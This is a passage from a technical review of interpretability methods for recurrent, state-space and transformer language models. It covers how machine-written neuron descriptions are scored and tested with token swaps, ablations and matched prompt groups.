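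In *A Circuit, Not The Circuit*, Jiang and Zhang (2026) came closer to testing single units. They selected Mamba channels and Mamba-2 heads whose gates responded strongly to the start-of-text token, then ablated them. In a Mamba-2 model with 2.7 billion parameters, ablating the heads raised the loss on the next few tokens by 1.73 nats. But ablating another set of 254 heads, only 13 of which were in the first set, did at least as much damage. The heads that respond to a token are therefore not the only heads that matter for it.

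When Jiang and Zhang removed only the input-dependent part of the selected heads' gates, the loss changed by at most 0.16 nats in the two main Mamba-2 models. This is compatible with the results of Yarden and colleagues, who changed gates at different tokens and tested a different task. Jiang and Zhang chose their heads from responses to ordinary text, without swapping tokens, so the selection is correlational.

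Other studies of Mamba use different units of analysis. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) measures how strongly tokens can influence the state, and *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) changes groups of directions. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) studies features that a second network extracts from Mamba's activations. One such feature responds to parts of web addresses, timestamps and hyphens, so even a learned feature can respond to several kinds of text. No study of Mamba seems to have swapped one token and tracked individual state entries yet.

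The Mamba results may not apply to other recent recurrent models. *Anatomy of Associative Recall in Fixed-State Recurrences* (2026) compares Mamba-2 with update rules like that of RWKV-7, another recurrent language model, but it does not test units. In RWKV-7, an update can also mix the contents of different entries, which makes a single entry harder to interpret. xLSTM, an extension of the LSTM, has one type of layer with a matrix memory and another that stores a single number per cell. Token swaps designed for LSTM units should work directly on the second type.

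## Machine-written explanations and their tests

A network with hundreds of thousands of units has too many top-activating lists for people to read. *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-4 to read them and write a description of each neuron in GPT-2 XL, a transformer with 1.5 billion parameters. Later studies of such descriptions have also concentrated on transformers. But a description like "activates on days of the week" is a claim about which tokens cause a response, so it needs the same kinds of test as a claim about a recurrent unit.

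### How a description gets its score

GPT-4 reads some of the texts that most activate a neuron, with the activation at each token, and writes a short description. A language model then predicts the activation at every token of a different text, given only the description and that text. The score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations. According to OpenAI's announcement, "Language models can explain neurons in language models", over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had descriptions that scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly.

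Predicting every activation takes a lot of compute, so later work often uses easier tasks. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) describes two of them. In detection, the language model judges whether any token in a text activates the unit. In fuzzing, it judges whether a highlighted token does.

Detection, fuzzing and simulation scores can disagree. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) reports a correlation of only about 0.45 between detection and simulation scores. One description scored 0.9 on fuzzing but 0.43 on detection, because it was specific about the tokens but too vague about the context they had to appear in. A recurrent unit that depends on much earlier text could easily get a description with the same flaw.

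### What a high score leaves open

None of these scores involves changing a token. For Karpathy's link unit, the descriptions "inside a link", "after two opening brackets" and "one character after any opening bracket" predict nearly the same activations on Wikipedia, so they would get nearly the same score. OpenAI acknowledges that even high-scoring explanations may fail on unfamiliar texts because they are "simply describing a correlation". The lists of top-activating examples also depend on the corpus, so a description based on them may be too narrow even before it is scored.

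The original score is also bad at catching descriptions that are too broad. Huang, Geiger and colleagues point out in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) that the score uses only ten texts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron activates only on "2000" but its description is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one text in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that any of the five random texts does is about 0.5%, so the score will almost always miss the mistake.

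*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) tests this weakness in image networks by adding extra labels to correct ones, which should lower the correlation. In two settings, a correlation over all the data fell in at least 99% of cases, but a correlation over top-activating and random samples fell in only 49% and 51% of cases.

A scorer may not need the description. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined fuzzing data for 500 features that a second network had extracted from GPT-2 small's activations. Most of the activating texts were 17-token excerpts with the strongest activation on the middle token. A rule that checked only whether the middle token was highlighted had a balanced accuracy of 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models that read the descriptions.

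The stored data didn't include the highlighting, so Chen reconstructed it from the software's code. When he instead assumed that the highlights in the non-activating texts were in random positions, the rule scored 0.880, which was not clearly better than the language models' scores. There was also little sign that the language models used this shortcut, though only 16 items per model could have revealed it.

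A useful control is to give the scorer another unit's description. On excerpts cut at random points, one scorer's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. The descriptions therefore contain information about the features, but they could still describe something that merely accompanies the cause of the activation.

### Writing texts to test a description

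A stronger test is to write texts that fit the description, along with close variants that don't, and run both through the network. These are invented results for the description "after two opening brackets":

| | Unit active | Unit inactive |
|---|---|---|
| 200 texts that fit, such as "[[a" | 150 | 50 |
| 200 close variants, such as "[xa" and "((a" | 30 | 170 |

The description has 50 false positives, which are texts that fit it but don't activate the unit, and 30 false negatives, which are texts that activate the unit but don't fit it. Precision, the share of fitting texts that activate the unit, is 150 out of 200, or 75%. Recall, the share of activating texts that fit the description, is 150 out of 180, or 83%.

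Recall depends on how many variants the researcher writes. With 2,000 variants and the same 15% error rate, it would fall to 33%, although neither the unit nor the description has changed. The error rates for the two groups are therefore easier to compare between studies than recall. The choice of variants also affects the results, and the rules for designing pairs by hand still apply when a language model writes them.

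Huang and colleagues ran a test of this kind on 300 neurons whose descriptions were among the best-scoring, at 0.8 or higher. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each description and put each one in a sentence. To find false negatives, they searched a large corpus for texts that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether those texts fit the description. Average precision was 0.64, meaning that about a third of the predicted activations didn't happen. Average recall was 0.50, so the descriptions failed to predict half of the real activations.

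A neuron described as responding to "days of the week" activated on "Wednesday" in one sentence but not on "Thursday" in another. It also activated on a sentence about Philadelphia. "Thursday" seems to have opened its sentence, while "Wednesday" came near the end, so the difference could be due to position rather than the day. Swapping the two words would settle this. The false-negative test is good at finding unrelated activations like the one on Philadelphia, but its texts came from a corpus, so they didn't systematically include close variants.

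The test texts can also be wrong. Huang and colleagues checked them by hand and found over 95% valid. Most mistakes involved spelling, which GPT-3.5 has no direct access to, so they used a program to check descriptions about spelling. For a character-level recurrent network, a program would often be better from the start.

Some descriptions are too vague to test. "Sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" may or may not include question marks, and over 30% of the descriptions contain the words "related to". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for descriptions. DeepBase's labelling functions are already written in one.

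### Whether the described neurons affect the output

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions identify neurons that affect the network's predictions. One of their examples is the prompt "The year after 2023 is". If a group of neurons represents the year, replacing their values with those from "The year after 2000 is" should make the network predict 2001.

They ran tests like this with numbers, verbs, time expressions and locations, choosing neurons by their descriptions, at random, or by how closely their activations tracked the relevant tokens. Neurons chosen by their descriptions did better than random ones on numbers, but only about as well on the other tasks. Neurons chosen by their activations did far better on every task, although this method had the advantage of using the test texts to choose them. They found no single neuron that could change the prediction by itself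 on any task.

These results are evidence against using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit. They are weaker evidence on whether the descriptions correctly identify the inputs that activate a neuron.

### Several conditions for one neuron

One reason for low recall is that a neuron may respond to several unrelated things. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by splitting each description. GPT-4o writes a broad description from the texts that activate the neuron most and breaks it into single conditions, and a clustering program groups the similar ones. GPT-4o then rewrites one condition from each group up to five times, producing eight candidates each time and keeping the highest-scoring one.

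The method changes only the description, not the text or the network. The score is again the correlation between real activations and those predicted by a language model. In three transformers, the method found an average of about two to six conditions per neuron. Rewriting raised the scores by 0.05 to 0.10, for example from 0.453 to 0.508 in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The main comparison is with the same method without rewriting, so it doesn't show whether splitting helps. Keeping the best of up to 40 candidates also inflates the score if the final figures come from the same texts used to choose the best candidate.

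The number of conditions reflects how GPT-4o's sentences cluster, which may differ from how the neuron behaves. For one neuron, the three final descriptions are the token "Rolla" (a town in Missouri), towns linked to notable institutions, and any populated place. The third includes the first two, so they can't be three separate causes. Comparing "the university in Rolla" with "the university in Madrid", and then with "a house in Madrid", would help decide between them.

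The final descriptions can also omit conditions that the first one included. GPT-4o first described another neuron as responding to "Calculate", "Compute" and similar words, but none of the six final descriptions mentions calculation. If the neuron does respond to those words, the omission would show up as false negatives in tests on new texts.

### Features that stay active but lose their effect

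*From Correlation to Cause* (Munigety, 2026) sets out five stages for testing a feature: state the hypotheses in advance, find candidate features, intervene on them, repeat the tests under new conditions, and measure how well the features work as monitors. Munigety applied the method to GPT-2 small, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". The features came from a sparse autoencoder, the same kind of second network Chen used.

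The first comparison changed the role of each name. All 16 names had a feature that was much more active when the name was the recipient than when it was the giver. But in these prompts the recipient's name always appears once and the giver's twice, so the features might instead respond to a name that isn't repeated. A prompt in which a third person gives the book would help separate the two explanations.

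Munigety then ablated features and measured the difference between the network's logits for the right and wrong names. Ablating a name's feature lowered this difference by an average of 0.67, from a baseline of about 3.7, on prompts where that name was the answer, and had almost no effect on other prompts. The features therefore contribute to the prediction, but the network can usually predict the right name without them, since it was still right on 98.4% of prompts with 15 features ablated at once.

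More selective features tended to have smaller effects, with a correlation of −0.56 across only ten features. A correlation that strong would arise by chance about 9% of the time. Rewording the prompts left the features strongly active but reduced the average effect of ablating them from 0.89 to 0.42 logits. A description of what activates a feature can therefore remain accurate when a claim about the feature's role in the output no longer holds.

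Used as monitors, the features perfectly distinguished prompts where their name was the recipient from other prompts. But the other prompts didn't contain the name, so a feature that only detected the name would also have scored perfectly. Prompts where the same name was the giver would have been a harder and more informative test.

### Comparing matched groups of prompts

*Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) starts from named concepts instead of machine-written descriptions. The concepts are 188 elements of the Python programming language, and the network is OpenCoder-1.5B, a transformer with 147,456 neurons. For each element, a program generates two groups of prompts. In group A, a word has its normal role, such as "for" starting a loop. In group B, the same word appears mainly in a comment, a string or a name.

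Wilam records each neuron's activation at the word and calculates

$$P_j = \operatorname{mean}_A\!\left(\frac{a_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right) - \operatorname{mean}_B\!\left(\frac{a_j-\mu_j}{\sigma_j}\right)$$

where $\mu_j$ and $\sigma_j$ are the neuron's mean and standard deviation on ordinary code at similar positions. A value of 2 means that the word's role changes the activation by two of the neuron's usual standard deviations. Each group has 720 prompts, and Wilam generates everything twice to measure how much the results depend on the particular names and surrounding code. The two sets of values were very similar, with a median cosine similarity of 0.986.

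The method also checks that the prompts are suitable. Randomly exchanging the A and B labels should remove the effect. In the 31 elements tested this way, the real effect was typically more than ten times the 95th percentile of the shuffled effects. For all eight compound statements, including "for", the prompts failed another check because the surrounding code differed between the two groups by more than the planned limit. Correcting this difference in the "for" prompts changed the result by about three times as much as generating new prompts did, so part of the apparent response to loops came from the surrounding code.

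OpenCoder reads from left to right, so only the text before "for" can distinguish the two groups, not the loop that follows. A neuron that is off inside comments and strings would therefore seem to respond to "for", and probably to many other keywords. Wilam found that the "for" neurons were concentrated among those that also responded to many other elements, which is consistent with this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

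Zeroing the 5% of neurons with the largest values raised the prediction error at positions where Python's grammar fixes the next token. The median increase was 0.40 nats more than for random sets of the same size, and the effect was larger than for random sets in 14 of the 16 elements tested. This shows that the groups matter, but each contains over 7,000 neurons, so the test gives little evidence about any one neuron.

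### What recurrent units would need

The network must start each text and its variant from the same state, as in any token swap. But a description is a general claim, so it should also be tested from states other than the zero state. A researcher could save the states that the network reaches after 20 ordinary passages, then run every pair from each saved state. If the description holds from some states but not others, it is missing a condition.

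The description also has to cover how the response starts, lasts and ends. "Active inside links" doesn't specify any of these. A better description of the link unit would make three claims, each with its own test:

| Claim | Edit | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| The second "[" starts the response | Replace it with "x" | The unit stays low |
| The response lasts whatever letters follow | Replace the letters in the link | The unit stays high |
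| "]" ends the response | Replace it with a letter | The unit stays high for longer |

The usual score, the correlation between predicted and real activations, would barely test the first and last claims. Suppose a unit is on during quotations of 100 characters and off during gaps of 300. A description that puts both switches one character late still predicts activations that correlate at 0.987 with the real ones. Scoring the predicted changes separately from the predicted levels would expose the error. The language model that writes the description also needs the trigger in its input, but a 17-token excerpt around the strongest activation may leave it out.

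Recurrent units also require a different rule for what counts as active. Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, but the units that store grammatical number in Lakretz and colleagues' network do so with negative values. The researcher can instead compare the change in a unit's activation between each text and its variant with the changes that control edits produce.

Finally, the texts must be longer than the unit's memory. The slowest unit that Chien and colleagues measured in a character-level network had a timescale of 50 characters. If the effect of earlier text keeps halving every 50 characters, about 6% remains after 200 characters and under 1% after 350. A test text for that unit would need several hundred characters before the edit, to remove the influence of the starting state, and several hundred after it that match the unedited version, to show when the response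 ends. For a cell whose state hardly decays, no length is enough to remove the starting state's influence, so the researcher has to vary that state directly.
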